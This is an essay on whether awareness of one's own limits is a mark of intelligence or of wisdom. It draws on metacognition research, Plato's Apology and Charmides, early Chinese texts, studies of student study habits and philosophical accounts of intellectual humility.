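# Is knowing one's own limits a mark of intelligence or of wisdom?

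## What is being asked?

Awareness of limits is the ability to tell what one does not know, cannot do or is likely to get wrong. Philosophers since Plato have connected it with wisdom, and for more than a century some psychologists have counted it as part of intelligence. The dispute is over which of the two it belongs to. People on either side may call it a "mark" or "marker" of intelligence or wisdom, and those words can mean several things.

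Suppose a brilliant surgeon learns new procedures faster than anyone else in her hospital and solves problems mid-operation that would defeat her colleagues, but never calls in another surgeon, even when she should. An average surgeon works more slowly and has fewer ideas, but he can tell when an operation is getting beyond him, and he calls for help. It seems natural to call him wise for this, though English speakers also say that somebody was smart enough to know when they were out of their depth.

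The General Medical Council's *Good medical practice*, the professional standards that doctors in the United Kingdom must meet, requires them to "recognise and work within the limits of your competence". These are two separate duties, because a doctor can recognise a limit and still exceed it.

In *The call, the save, and the threat*, Novick, Lingard and Cristancho (2015) interviewed 14 consultant surgeons at three Canadian hospital sites about asking a colleague for help when an operation took an unexpected turn. The surgeons said that by calling they could lose control of the operation, their image as competent practitioners, and the chance to develop their own judgment. They also gave reasons for calling that had little to do with lacking skill, among them "saving face" and "political cover". Whether a surgeon calls is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of whether she knows her limits,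 since she may know she needs help and not call, or call mainly for cover. The contrast works only if we suppose that the brilliant surgeon does not notice she is in trouble and that the average one calls because he notices he is.

### Intelligence, wisdom and metacognition

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, but they have never agreed on an exact wording. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen different definitions. The definitions still share a common core, and 52 professors signed one version of it in a 1997 editorial, which listed reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

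Gignac and Szodorai object that this is a list of examples. They propose that intelligence is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through perception and thought. The word "novel" excludes practised expertise, so a surgeon's intelligence shows in how quickly she handles an unfamiliar operation, not one she has done a thousand times. "Maximal" separates what people can do from what they usually do. The two differ widely, since measured intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. IQ tests try to measure maximal capacity with tasks such as completing patterns, holding items in memory and solving number problems. Examiners score each answer against one that experts agree is right.

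Looking up the word "intelligence" can't settle the question, because definitions differ. Neither the professors' list nor the proposed replacement mentions knowing one's limits. But a 2011 definition by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, which Gignac and Szodorai quote in a footnote, includes thinking about one's own thinking.

Wisdom is harder to define. In a textbook on the subject, the psychologists Sternberg and Glück decline to give an exact definition because the field has no consensus. A working definition is good understanding and judgment about how to live and what to do in hard human situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), theorists agree that a wise person has a good grasp of how to live well, and many think of her as someone to ask for advice in a difficult situation. They disagree about whether that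 grasp is knowledge, understanding or well-justified belief, whether she must also know academic subjects, and whether she has to live well herself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly treats sound judgment in complex situations as the core of wisdom, and distinguishes wisdom from merely having knowledge.

On any of these accounts, a person can be highly intelligent but not wise. Aristotle thought Thales and Anaxagoras came close to this, because they knew remarkable and difficult things but were ignorant of what was good for them. He called their knowledge theoretical wisdom, but many later philosophers would not call it wisdom at all.

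Some descriptions of wisdom include awareness of limits. The philosopher Robert Nozick listed many things a wise person needs to understand, among them which limitations are unavoidable and how to accept them. Psychologists who study wise reasoning treat recognition of the limits of one's knowledge as one of its main parts. These descriptions show what the writers think wisdom is, but not whether they are right. That remains part of the question, since anyone can make a quality part of wisdom by defining wisdom to include it.

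Awareness of limits also overlaps with what psychologists call metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. According to *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025), the child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for talking about language. He used it to mean a person's knowledge of attention, memory, problem-solving and other mental activities, including their own. Experiments on the subject had begun by 1965, when Josef Hart showed that when people can't recall a name, their feeling that they know it reliably predicts whether they will be able to remember it.

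Metacognition includes more than knowing one's limits, since it also covers knowing what one does know and planning how to learn the rest. But it leaves out limits that are not a matter of thinking, such as those of a surgeon whose hands have begun to shake, and she may be well or poorly aware of them.

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, which is judging how well one knows something or is doing a task, and control, which is changing what one does in response. The division comes from Nelson and Narens (1990). *Metamemory* describes the mind as working on two levels. A person remembers, reads or calculates on the lower "object-level", while the upper "meta-level" holds a running model of that activity. Monitoring sends information up to keep the model current, and control sends information down to start, continue, change or stop the activity.

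Control without monitoring gives a system no information about what it controls, just as speaking into a telephone gives the speaker no information about the other end. Nelson and Narens called a system that can monitor but not control "spylike", and gave the example of a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history. The surgeon who knows she needs help but does not call for it is in much the same position, except that nobody has forbidden her to act.

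Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, give examples of monitoring, such as judging one's confidence in an answer or estimating how long a task will take, and of control, such as looking something up, asking a question or redoing a calculation. They then describe university students who knew they would learn more by spreading their study over several weeks and planned at the start of the semester to do so, but still crammed in the last day or two before the exam.

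It is often hard to tell which half has failed. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get it right on a later test. They then recalled 49 per cent. They may have misjudged how much they had learned, which would be a failure of monitoring, or they may have had doubts and stopped anyway. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and Nelson and Narens wanted more research on the role of motivation.

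Proust explains that monitoring can rest on a feeling that arises during the task, such as the sense that a word is on the tip of one's tongue, or on beliefs about one's abilities. Those beliefs may come from experience, but also from other people's opinions or from stereotypes. The average surgeon might feel that he is losing control of the operation, or he might reason that he has done it only twice before.

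### What kinds of limit there are

When people talk about knowing one's limits, they tend to think of gaps in knowledge, which were also the main concern of Plato's Socrates. In *Intellectual Humility*, a paper on the virtue of taking the right attitude to one's intellectual limits, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) include ignorance of some subject, mistakes such as forgetting an appointment, unreliable faculties such as bad eyesight or a bad memory, skills one has never learned, and faults of intellectual character such as a habit of jumping to conclusions. Definitions of intellectual humility as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, such as the one in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, seem to cover fewer kinds of limit.

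A person can know some of their limits well and be unaware of others. A brilliant surgeon may be able to name every technique she has not mastered, yet not realize that she grows careless late at night or stops listening when a junior colleague disagrees with her. Faults of character are probably the hardest to see, because they distort the judgment needed to detect them. A missing fact is easier to notice, because a person who lacks it can't answer when asked.

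Research on memory gives some reason to expect this unevenness. Nelson and Narens distinguished three judgments that learners make: how easy something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they still know something they can't recall at the moment. These judgments did not correlate highly with one another, which suggested to them that each tracks a somewhat different aspect of memory. Son and Hausman conclude more broadly from later work that the accuracy of people's self-monitoring depends heavily on what they are learning and how. If that is right, a claim that someone knows her limits needs to specify which limits she knows.

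### Part, condition or sign

The word "marker" is also ambiguous. It could mean a part of something, a condition for it, or a sign of it. In an infection, for example, microbes multiplying in the body are part of the infection. Exposure to the microbe is a condition for it, because nobody catches measles without encountering the virus, though plenty of people encounter it and stay well. A fever is a sign of infection but not part of it. Some infections cause no fever, and heatstroke raises body temperature without an infection.

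"Knowing one's limits is a mark of wisdom" can mean that such knowledge is part of wisdom, that nobody can be wise without it, or that people who have it are more likely to be wise. The same three readings apply to intelligence, which makes six claims in all. They are easy to confuse because some overlap. An essential part of something is also a condition for it, but not every part is essential. Memory span, for example, is one of the abilities that make up intelligence as psychologists measure it, yet someone with a poor memory for lists can still be highly intelligent. A condition also need not be a part. Aristotle believed that practical wisdom takes long experience of life to develop, and one can agree without thinking that the years are part of the wisdom.

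The claim about parts concerns what wisdom or intelligence is, so it calls for conceptual argument. Battaly, Whitcomb and colleagues (2019), in *Response*, explain the method with an example that goes back to Plato. Knowledge and true belief are correlated, but they are not the same thing. Suppose a man believes, purely out of racial prejudice, that his neighbour is an undocumented immigrant, and he happens to be right. His belief is true, but it is not knowledge. A survey of how often true beliefs amount to knowledge would not have revealed the difference. Philosophers also consider cases that hardly ever occur, because a far-fetched example, so long as it is possible, counts against a definition as much as a common one does. Psychologists argue about definitions too, but they also tend to ask whether a definition can guide the design of a test.

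The claim about conditions, that nobody can be wise without knowing their limits, would be refuted by a single wise person who does not know theirs. Philosophers have tested other supposed conditions of wisdom with counterexamples like this. Dennis Whitcomb, arguing against the view that the wise must live well or even want to, imagined a deeply depressed man who knows how to live and gives excellent advice but wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would call him wise. Others answer that if the man truly does not care, he is merely knowledgeable. Their disagreement shows that a counterexample has force only for people who accept its description. The kind of counterexample needed also depends on the kind of condition. An imagined case is enough to refute a claim about what the word "wise" implies, but refuting the claim that people in fact become wise only by learning their limits requires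 an actual person who became wise another way.

Exceptions are far weaker evidence against the claim about signs. Awareness of one's limits is a sign of wisdom if a person who has it is more likely to be wise than a person who lacks it, or P(W | A) > P(W | not A), where W is being wise and A is being aware of one's limits. The evidence for that is a correlation across many people. If the brilliant surgeon really is intelligent and really does not know her limits, she refutes the claim that intelligence requires such awareness, but not the claim that intelligent people usually have more of it. Someone who thinks intelligence requires it has to deny that she is as intelligent as she looks.

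Correlations are also hard to interpret because a sign can have more than one cause. Son and Hausman point out that people with a diagnosis of depression are less overconfident than the general population, so a modest estimate of oneself may reflect mood as much as insight. Researchers also need a measure of awareness that does not simply rise with ability at the task, and they must measure awareness separately from intelligence or wisdom. If a test of wisdom gives points for admitting ignorance, people who admit ignorance will score higher, and their scores will be very little evidence of whether they are wise.

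Knowing one's limits need not belong to only one of the two qualities. It could belong to both, as arithmetic belongs to both accountancy and engineering. It could also belong to neither. Son and Hausman defend that position for intelligence. They regard metacognition as "related but distinct", something that helps people use their abilities without being one of those abilities, and one could say the same about wisdom. Or different forms of it could belong to each. A surgeon might show one quality by noticing that the bleeding is beyond his skill, and the other by knowing that he tends to wait too long before he admits it.

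## Was Socrates wise because he knew that he did not know?

The most famous case for treating awareness of limits as wisdom is Socrates's account of himself in the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates's speech at his trial in Athens in 399 BCE. He was charged with corrupting the young and not believing in the city's gods. In Harold North Fowler's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914), Socrates tells the jury that he owes his reputation to "a sort of wisdom" and offers the god of Delphi as his witness.

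Socrates' friend Chaerephon once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess replied that no one was. The answer baffled Socrates, who was conscious of not being wise about anything but believed that the god could not lie. After long hesitation, he went looking for someone wiser to show the oracle as a counterexample.

Socrates began with a politician who was thought wise by many people and by himself. After questioning him, Socrates concluded that neither of them knew anything "fine and good", but that only the politician believed he did. "What I do not know I do not think I know either", he tells the jury, and in this one small respect he was wiser. Other politicians did no better. The poets could not explain their own poems, and almost any bystander could have discussed them more sensibly. Socrates decided that the poets wrote by inspiration, as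 prophets speak, and that because of their poetry they thought they were the wisest of men in other things too.

The craftsmen did know many fine things that Socrates did not, as he had expected. But because each good craftsman practised his art well, he also thought himself very wise in the most important matters, and this folly overshadowed what he knew. Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their wisdom and their folly or neither, and he chose neither. He concluded that the oracle meant that only the god is really wise, that human wisdom is worth little or nothing, and that the wisest human being is the one who recognises, as Socrates does, that his own wisdom is worthless.

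These craftsmen overestimate themselves, as does the brilliant surgeon who never calls for help. But she misjudges her limits within her own craft, whereas Socrates never complains that a craftsman took on work his craft could not do. A closer match would be a surgeon who called for help whenever she should, but who thought her success in surgery made her an authority on how other people ought to live.

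### What Socrates said he knew

Socrates doesn't say "I know that I know nothing" in the *Apology*, though people often sum up the story with that slogan. In *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge*, Lesher (1987) counts nine places in the speech where Socrates claims knowledge. Some are everyday claims, such as that his questioning makes people hate him. One is the moral claim that it is evil to do injustice and to disobey a superior, whether god or man. His denials of knowledge are also narrower than the slogan. The ignorance he shares with the politician concerns the fine and the good, and he says he knew "practically nothing" compared with the craftsmen.

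Socrates says he knows that disobeying a god is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with his denial that he has knowledge of virtue. The classicist Gregory Vlastos proposed that Socrates used "know" in two senses. He denied having certain knowledge but could claim to know, in a weaker sense, any belief that had survived his cross-examination. Lesher objects that Socrates never treats his moral claims as open to revision and elsewhere insists that a word names a single quality. Lesher instead proposes that Socrates knows that particular actions are wrong without knowing what virtue is or how people acquire it. Brown, in *Plato's Socrates and His Conception of Philosophy*, suggests that the moral claims Socrates says he knows, such as that the good obey the better, are nearly true by definition, though he grants that the dialogues offer little direct support for this. On all three readings, Socrates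 knows some things and is aware that he does.

Brown also finds three kinds of wisdom in the story: the craftsman's mastery of one kind of work, wisdom about "the biggest things", which he takes to mean how to live, and "human wisdom", which is grasping that one lacks the second kind. Socrates claims only human wisdom, so he can say without contradiction that he is not wise and that the oracle was right. In any case, the oracle only compared Socrates with other people, so he could be as wise as anyone alive and still not be wise, just as the tallest child in a nursery class need not be tall.

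### Wisdom as humility

Philosophers have nevertheless tried to extract a definition of wisdom from the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, a separate entry from the 2026 one on analytic philosophy, examines several that take the form "a person is wise if and only if" she meets some condition. A definition like this makes two claims: that everyone who meets the condition is wise, so the condition is sufficient, and that nobody else is, so it is necessary. The simplest version is this:

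*A person is wise if and only if she believes she is not wise.*

Believing that you are not wise is not enough to make you wise, since many people who believe this are right. A gambler who has lost his house may sincerely call himself a fool and be back at the table the following week. The belief is not necessary either, because a wise person could recognize her own wisdom, and too much modesty might stop her from giving advice that others need.

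The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the definition misreads Socrates, who must on some level have thought himself wise, since he believed the oracle. This objection is less convincing, because by his own account he was conscious of not being wise and also sure that the god could not lie, and he was puzzled because he believed both. A better objection is that the definition undermines itself. Someone who accepts it and believes she is not wise can infer that she is wise, but once she does, she no longer meets the condition.

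Socrates exposed people by showing that they lacked knowledge they claimed to have, so perhaps the humility that matters is about knowledge:

*A person is wise if and only if she believes she does not know anything.*

A student who has just heard the argument that all of life might be a dream may believe for an afternoon that she knows nothing, but this does not make her wise. Wisdom doesn't require that belief either, since a wise person can hardly advise a friend while believing that she doesn't know who the friend is. If it did, Socrates himself would not be wise, because he says he knows a number of things. He also credits the craftsmen with real knowledge, and might have thought them wise if they had claimed to know no more than they did.

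The 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a narrower proposal that fits the *Apology* better:

*A person is wise to the extent that she does not believe she knows the answers to the most important and perplexing philosophical questions.*

These are questions such as what justice or virtue is. The entry's counterexample is an honest beginner in philosophy, who readily admits that she knows none of the answers but has not become wise by admitting it. The proposal requires only that a person lack a certain belief, so someone who has never thought about justice also meets the requirement. It may also exclude some wise people, because an extremely wise person might come to know some of the answers and realise that she did. And if wisdom is supposed to guide people in living well, humility about philosophy doesn't provide that guidance.

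Another possible answer is that Socrates was wise because he saw how little human wisdom is worth compared with a god's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this explains how valuable wisdom is but not what it is, and that a person could understand the point and still be foolish.

All these proposals concern what a person believes or fails to believe about herself. Swartwood and Tiberius, in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, discuss a stronger condition, that she really is ignorant of the most important things and is aware of it. They imagine a man called Jones who has this awareness but has no interest in learning what matters or in improving himself. It would be odd to call him wise. They argue that Socrates valued awareness of ignorance because it drove people to look for a deep understanding of what is good. In that case it is a step towards wisdom, and someone who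 has taken it may still be far from wise. Some people will not go any further. Brown points out that the people Socrates refuted might despair or come to hate inquiry, and the *Apology* shows that many of them hated Socrates.

### Wisdom as accuracy

The politician's fault was that he was mistaken about himself, and a person who underrates her knowledge is mistaken too. This suggests defining wisdom by accuracy:

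*A person is wise if and only if, for every proposition p, she believes she knows p if and only if she does know p.*

Someone can violate the condition by claiming too much knowledge, like a craftsman who wrongly thinks he knows how the city should be run, or too little, like a competent surgeon who doubts a skill he has. In his remark about the politician, Socrates says only that he avoids claiming too much. Lesher stresses how modest this is and calls it merely "an expertise in not thinking". Even a newborn baby avoids this error, because it has no opinions about its own knowledge. Socrates asks for more when he interprets the oracle, since the wisest person has to recognise her lack of wisdom, which no baby does.

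Taken as a definition, perfect accuracy excludes everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Socrates, Maimonides, Einstein and Gandhi among the candidates for wisdom who must have thought they knew things they did not. An ancient astronomer with excellent reasons for believing that the sun circles the earth would lose her claim to wisdom over that one error, even if nobody discovered it for a thousand years. The obvious repair is to excuse mistakes that are nobody's fault:

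*A person is wise if and only if, for every proposition p, she believes she knows p if and only if her belief in p is highly justified.*

The astronomer can now count as wise. Some philosophers would still object that people can be justified without realising it, so a wise person might hold a well-founded belief and not think it amounted to knowledge. It is also unclear whether Socrates held this view. The people he questioned could not defend their opinions, but someone can have good grounds for a belief and still fail to defend it under relentless questioning. Plato reports the outcome of these conversations and not their details, so we can't tell whether these people lacked good grounds or only failed to defend their beliefs.

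Both accuracy definitions also face a simpler problem, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a person who knows very little, and nothing important, but judges this correctly. Such a person might know his address, the price of bread, the local bus times and a few hundred similar facts, and claim to know exactly these things. If asked whether courage can be taught, whether he should forgive his brother or what to say to a dying friend, he would say he doesn't know.

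The first accuracy definition requires only that a person know exactly those propositions he believes he knows, and this man does. He also meets the revised definition, because his few beliefs are highly justified and he claims no others as knowledge. Both definitions therefore count him as wise, even though he is the sort of person nobody would go to for advice.

The equation K = C can hold whatever K contains. Accuracy is easier for a person who knows less, because they have less knowledge to overlook. Someone who knew nothing and claimed nothing would score perfectly, because both sets would be empty.

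A defender of the theory could require that the man also know, of each question he can't answer, that he can't answer it. His silence would then reflect real awareness of his limits, but he would still have nothing to say to his dying friend. The defender could also require him to see which gaps matter, so that he minds not knowing how to treat his brother more than not knowing how many bricks are in his house. This does make him look wiser, but only because he now has some knowledge of what is important in life.

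Awareness of one's limits is therefore not enough for wisdom, whether that awareness is a low opinion of one's knowledge or an accurate one. Calling the man with the bus times wise would avoid this conclusion, but only by abandoning the idea that wisdom involves good judgment in hard situations. Awareness of limits may still be necessary for wisdom, or one part of it. The encyclopedia suggests that wise people may claim knowledge only where they have very good reasons, and theorists today disagree about how much of this a definition of wisdom should include.

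Socrates's claim to be wiser than the politician is also defensible, because if two people know equally little about what matters, it is reasonable to call the one who realises it wiser. His comparison with the craftsmen is harder to defend, because they know more than he does and he still says he is better off.

Brown asks what could justify Socrates in thinking himself better off than the craftsmen. Brown's explanation is that Socrates had spent years testing his beliefs about how to live, and had ended up with better ones than theirs. Without grounds for confidence in those beliefs, his awareness of his own ignorance would not have entitled him to think himself better off. Such awareness might keep people from acting rashly, but Socrates was hardly cautious. He challenged ordinary Athenian values and insisted that he would not stop, even to save his life. If Brown is right, Socrates preferred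 his own condition largely because of what he had learned about how to live.

### Can anyone know what they know?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates examines the same ability much more critically. The dialogue concerns *sophrosyne*, a virtue that W. R. M. Lamb translates as "temperance" and others as moderation, self-control or soundness of mind, so it is not officially about wisdom. But Socrates's main opponent, Critias, proposes that temperance is knowing oneself, and under questioning he turns this into a "science" of itself, of all the other sciences and of the lack of science. "Science" here means expert knowledge of any kind, including medicine and building. Socrates infers from this definition that only the temperate person will be able to tell what he knows and does not know, and what other people know or merely think they know.

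This is close to what Socrates seems to do in the *Apology*, yet he doubts that such knowledge is possible. He first compares it with other powers. No vision sees itself and other visions but no colour, and no fear is a fear only of fears. The problem is worse for quantities, because anything greater than itself would also have to be smaller than itself. But Socrates says that self-application is impossible for quantities and only doubtful in other cases, and that it would take a great man to settle the matter. His caution is justified, since people form beliefs about their own beliefs all the time, and psychologists study this as monitoring. Critias's science is peculiar because it is supposed to be about knowledge and nothing else.

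That restriction causes the more serious problem. Socrates supposes, for the sake of argument, that the science exists. A doctor knows about health through medicine, and a builder knows about building through the builder's art. Someone whose only expertise was in knowledge itself could tell that he knew something, but not that it was medicine. A summary of the dialogue on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, describes this as the difference between knowing *what* one knows and knowing only *that* one knows. Socrates finds it easier to believe that people could know only that they know, but knowing what they know is the only one of the two that would clearly be useful.

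He then imagines a temperate man trying to tell a real doctor from a quack. The man must judge whether the supposed doctor's claims about health and disease are true and whether his treatments are right, and he needs to know medicine to judge either. Only another doctor could do this, so temperance alone would never expose a quack.

If this is right, it should apply to one's own limits too. A surgeon can tell that an operation is getting beyond his ability partly because he knows enough surgery to recognize the signs. Psychologists have since tested a related idea, known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, that people who lack a skill tend not to notice that they lack it.

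But the argument can't show that people are unable to recognise any limits outside their expertise. A bus driver knows that he can't take out an appendix. People need almost no knowledge of surgery to realise that they have no surgical training, but they need much more to identify the exact limits of partial competence. Laypeople can also judge doctors indirectly, by whether their patients recover or by what other doctors think of them. Both methods provide some evidence, though they are fallible and the second relies on other doctors' medical knowledge.

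Socrates's own method suggests another way round the difficulty. If a man contradicts himself, at least one of the things he has said is false, so he doesn't know everything he claims to know. A listener can see this without being an expert in the subject. But a quack whose story is consistent will pass the test. Brown raises the same worry about the beliefs that Socrates had tested on himself, which could be perfectly consistent and still be false. In the *Apology*, Plato has Socrates complain that whenever he refuted somebody, the bystanders took him to be wise about the subject, apparently because they assumed that only an expert can refute another expert.

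### What good would it do?

Plato's Socrates asks how people would benefit from knowing exactly what they and others knew, supposing this were possible. At first the benefit seems obvious, since they would leave anything they did not understand to those who did. In what he calls his dream, Socrates describes a city run on this principle. No false pilot, doctor or general goes undetected, and the citizens enjoy better health, safer voyages and well-made shoes.

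Socrates then grants that they would live according to knowledge, but doubts that they would be happy and asks which knowledge would make them so. Critias rules out shoemaking, brass-working and skill at draughts, thinks knowledge of health more likely, and settles on knowledge of good and evil. Socrates protests that Critias has been dragging him round in circles. Without knowledge of good and evil, he says, medicine will still cure people and pilots will still prevent deaths at sea, but we can't count on any of it being done well and for our benefit.

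A surgeon, for example, might know precisely which operations he can perform, and still faultlessly operate on a dying patient who would have been better off spending her last weeks at home. He would have judged his own competence correctly but failed to understand what would be good for her.

Critias then argues that if temperance presides over all the sciences, it also presides over the science of good, and so benefits us. Socrates replies that temperance would not produce health, because medicine does that. By the same reasoning, it would not produce benefit, because the knowledge of good and evil does that. Socrates goes too far. A hospital manager who sends every patient to the right surgeon cures nobody herself, but more patients recover because of her, and Socrates's own dream allows for benefits of this kind. His argument shows that awareness of limits does not guarantee a good outcome,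 but not that such awareness is useless.

Socrates had earlier suggested a smaller benefit: a person with this knowledge would learn other things more easily and be better at questioning people about what he had learned. He and Critias drop the idea because they had hoped for something greater. But this part of the discussion comes closest to intelligence as psychologists usually describe it, which includes the ability to learn quickly.

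The conversation ends without a definition. Socrates still believes temperance is a great good, and he blames himself for searching badly. He also regrets granting that a person can somehow know things he does not know at all, which he now finds irrational. This puzzle, at least, has a fairly simple answer. To know that I don't know the capital of Mongolia, I have to understand the question, but I don't have to know the answer.

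Scholars disagree about whether Plato was criticising Socrates's idea of self-knowledge or only Critias's. Plato's first readers knew that Critias had gone on to lead the oligarchs who executed hundreds of Athenians in 404 BCE, so they had reason to distrust his idea of a science fit to govern a city. Socrates claims no such science in the *Apology*. As Lesher notes, he says only that he does not think he knows what he doesn't, which is less than Critias's definition requires. Doubts about whether the science is possible therefore matter little to his claim. The doubt about its benefit is more serious for him. It resembles the problem with the man who knows the bus times, who is right about what he knows but doesn't know what is good.

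### Two Chinese sayings

Early Chinese texts contain similar remarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites passage 2.17 of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, and chapter 71 of the *Daodejing*, a founding text of Daoism, for the idea that knowing one's own ignorance involves wisdom. Both passages can be translated in more than one way, and the choice affects how closely they resemble what Socrates said.

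In the *Analects*, Confucius tells a disciple that *zhi* is treating what you know as known and what you don't know as not known. The written word could mean either knowledge or wisdom, so the saying can be translated either way. If it means knowledge, Confucius may be explaining what it takes to know something, and talking about wisdom only indirectly. On both translations he asks the disciple to acknowledge his knowledge as well as his ignorance, so the saying is closer to the accuracy theories than to the humility theories. But it is advice to a pupil, and advice can be good without being a complete definition, so the example of the man with the bus times does not count against it.

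The *Daodejing* chapter opens, word for word, with roughly "know not know, highest". This could mean that it is best to know that one does not know, which is very close to Socrates, or that it is best to know and yet regard oneself as not knowing. A sage who did the latter would be underrating herself, which the accuracy theories would count as a mistake. The next line is less ambiguous and describes thinking one knows when one does not as a sickness, which was exactly the politician's trouble. According to the chapter, the sage stays free of this sickness by recognising it as one. Awareness of one's limits then protects against a particular kind of folly, which is a smaller claim than that it makes a person wise.

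The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports work by Morrow and Ryan on how, in the *Analects*, a wise person's recognition of her limitations shapes her role in politics. The definitions drawn from the *Apology*, by contrast, concern only what a wise person believes.

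## Must a wise person know their limits and act on them?

A surgeon who knows he needs help but carries on alone can do as much harm as one who doesn't realize he needs it. A definition of wisdom that covers only beliefs may therefore leave out something important.

The best-documented cases of people knowing a limit but not acting on it involve students. Son and Hausman describe students who planned to spread out their study and then crammed. These students took part in research by Blasiman, Dunlosky and Rawson. According to a summary in The Teaching Professor, a publication for university teachers, the researchers asked 268 undergraduates how they intended to prepare for their exams, then surveyed them six more times during the semester about what they had done. The students planned to study for 5.5 hours over the six days before an exam. On average they studied for 2.5 hours, mostly on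 the day before the exam and the day of the exam.

Rowell, Walck-Shannon and Frey (2020), in *Intended and Actual Changes in Study Behaviors*, had psychology students write a study plan for their second exam. The students used more active methods than they had for the first exam, as planned, but struggled to space out their work. A general weakness of will doesn't explain this very well, because the same students kept one resolution and broke another.

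Students may know that a study method works and still not use it. In *A closer look at students’ knowledge of effective learning strategies*, Carpenter and Sanchez (2025) analysed survey answers from 185 undergraduates, 67 of whom rated the effectiveness of spacing at nine or ten out of ten. When asked why they might not use it, 55 per cent of these 67 said it took too much planning or preparation, 54 per cent said it took too much time, and only 1 per cent said it did not help them learn. Carpenter and Sanchez conclude that lack of awareness does not explain why students avoid good strategies. That goes too far, because this analysis left out students who rated spacing lower, and in the full sample students who rated it higher also used it somewhat more (r = 0.31). The question also asked only why the 67 *might* not use spacing, so some of them may use it regularly. But Duany Rea, Wang and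 colleagues (2022) report a similar gap in *Students Can (Mostly) Recognize Effective Learning*. Their participants could generally pick out effective methods in descriptions of other students, but were unlikely to say they used those methods themselves.

Cramming isn't always foolish. The Teaching Professor points out that it often gets students the grades they need, and Son and Hausman cite evidence that people sometimes procrastinate deliberately, to put off feelings of difficulty or failure. They warn against dismissing this as laziness when nobody knows the mechanism. Still, a student who wanted to remember the material, planned accordingly and then crammed has failed by her own standards. She has also had a chance to learn another of her limits, that she doesn't keep to study plans, and she could act on it by arranging to meet a friend in the library every Tuesday.

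### Four accounts of intellectual humility

Philosophers disagree about whether intellectual humility includes responding well to one's limits as well as knowing them. Whitcomb and colleagues compare three accounts of the trait before defending their own.

On the first account, which comes from Allan Hazlett, humility is a disposition to form proper beliefs about how well supported one's own beliefs are. Arrogant people overestimate that support and servile people underestimate it. This account resembles the accuracy theories of wisdom, and it faces a difficult case: a man who rightly believes that his opinions on current affairs are wholly unjustified but pretends to have knowledge anyway. He pontificates about economics and foreign policy, turns hostile when questioned, and belittles others to feel better about himself. Unlike the politician whom Socrates questioned, he does not think he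 knows what he doesn't know. Yet he is no humbler than the politician, and he may be worse, since the politician was at least sincere.

The second account defines humility as a disposition to underestimate one's strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues adapt it from Julia Driver, who was writing about modesty. They object that someone can underrate his talents and still have no idea of his limitations, or fly into a rage when a colleague mentions one. Humility also doesn't require underestimation, since a scientist who knows exactly how good she is can also know her weak points, admit them and work on them. The same objections apply to defining humility as an accurate view of one's strengths. A woman whose family belittled her throughout childhood may underrate her abilities all her life, but that shows a lack of proper pride rather than humility.

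Robert Roberts and Jay Wood approach humility through the vices opposed to it, above all vanity and arrogance. From their work, Whitcomb and colleagues derive a third account, on which humility is an unusually low concern for one's own intellectual status and entitlements. Whitcomb and colleagues offer the counterexample of Professor P, a brilliant philosopher so absorbed in the pursuit of knowledge that he never thinks about status. He still lacks humility, because when somebody finds a mistake in his work, his first response is to justify it, cover it up or explain it away. A woman in a profession dominated by men may be humble and still care about her status, because she and her family would suffer if she ignored it.

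Church and Barrett (2017), in a handbook chapter also called *Intellectual Humility*, add two cases against the third account. In the first, Emma, an expert zoologist who cares nothing for status, disagrees with an ignorant pretender called Bruce about the scientific name of a whelk, and treats him as her intellectual equal. Church and Barrett think this is a fault, but under the third account it would be humility. In the second, Bruce is alone on a desert island, telling himself that all his zoological judgments are right. With no community to impress, he can't be concerned about his status, so he seems to be humble under that account.

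Neither case is decisive. Roberts and Wood allow a humble person to know that she is the better zoologist, so they can say that Emma has simply weighed the evidence badly. They also define humility as a low *dispositional* concern, and a disposition can persist when nothing triggers it. Bruce would presumably start showing off again as soon as a ship arrived. But what he tells himself on the island still seems arrogant, and the arrogance has more to do with his opinion of his own judgments than with wanting an audience.

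Whitcomb and colleagues argue that intellectual humility consists in being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Proper attentiveness means that a limitation comes to mind when the occasion calls for it, so a humble person need not think about hers most of the time. Arrogant people attend to their limitations too little, and servile people too much.

Owning a limitation means responding to it in four ways once one is aware of it. The first is to believe that one has the limitation and to attribute its bad effects to it. An associate dean fails to do this if he knows he is terrible with budgets but blames the recession when he overspends. The second is to act appropriately, by admitting the limitation, deferring to others or looking for more information. A person fails to do this if he knows he is a poor judge of people's ages but always insists on his guesses.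 The third is to care about the limitation. A student doesn't care if he agrees with his teachers that he can't construct an essay but feels that it doesn't matter. The fourth is to feel some regret or dismay, without hostility. A philosopher who laughs off his loose arguments as a charming quirk lacks this regret.

The appropriate response to a limitation depends on the circumstances. A young person might try to overcome a poor memory, for instance, while an old one might do better to accept it.

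By this standard, the surgeon who knows he is in difficulty and won't call for help is aware of his limit but doesn't own it. The crammer may believe that she leaves things too late, care about it and regret it, but still fail to act, so she has only three of the four components. But owning a limit is a disposition, and one crammed exam doesn't show that she lacks that disposition.

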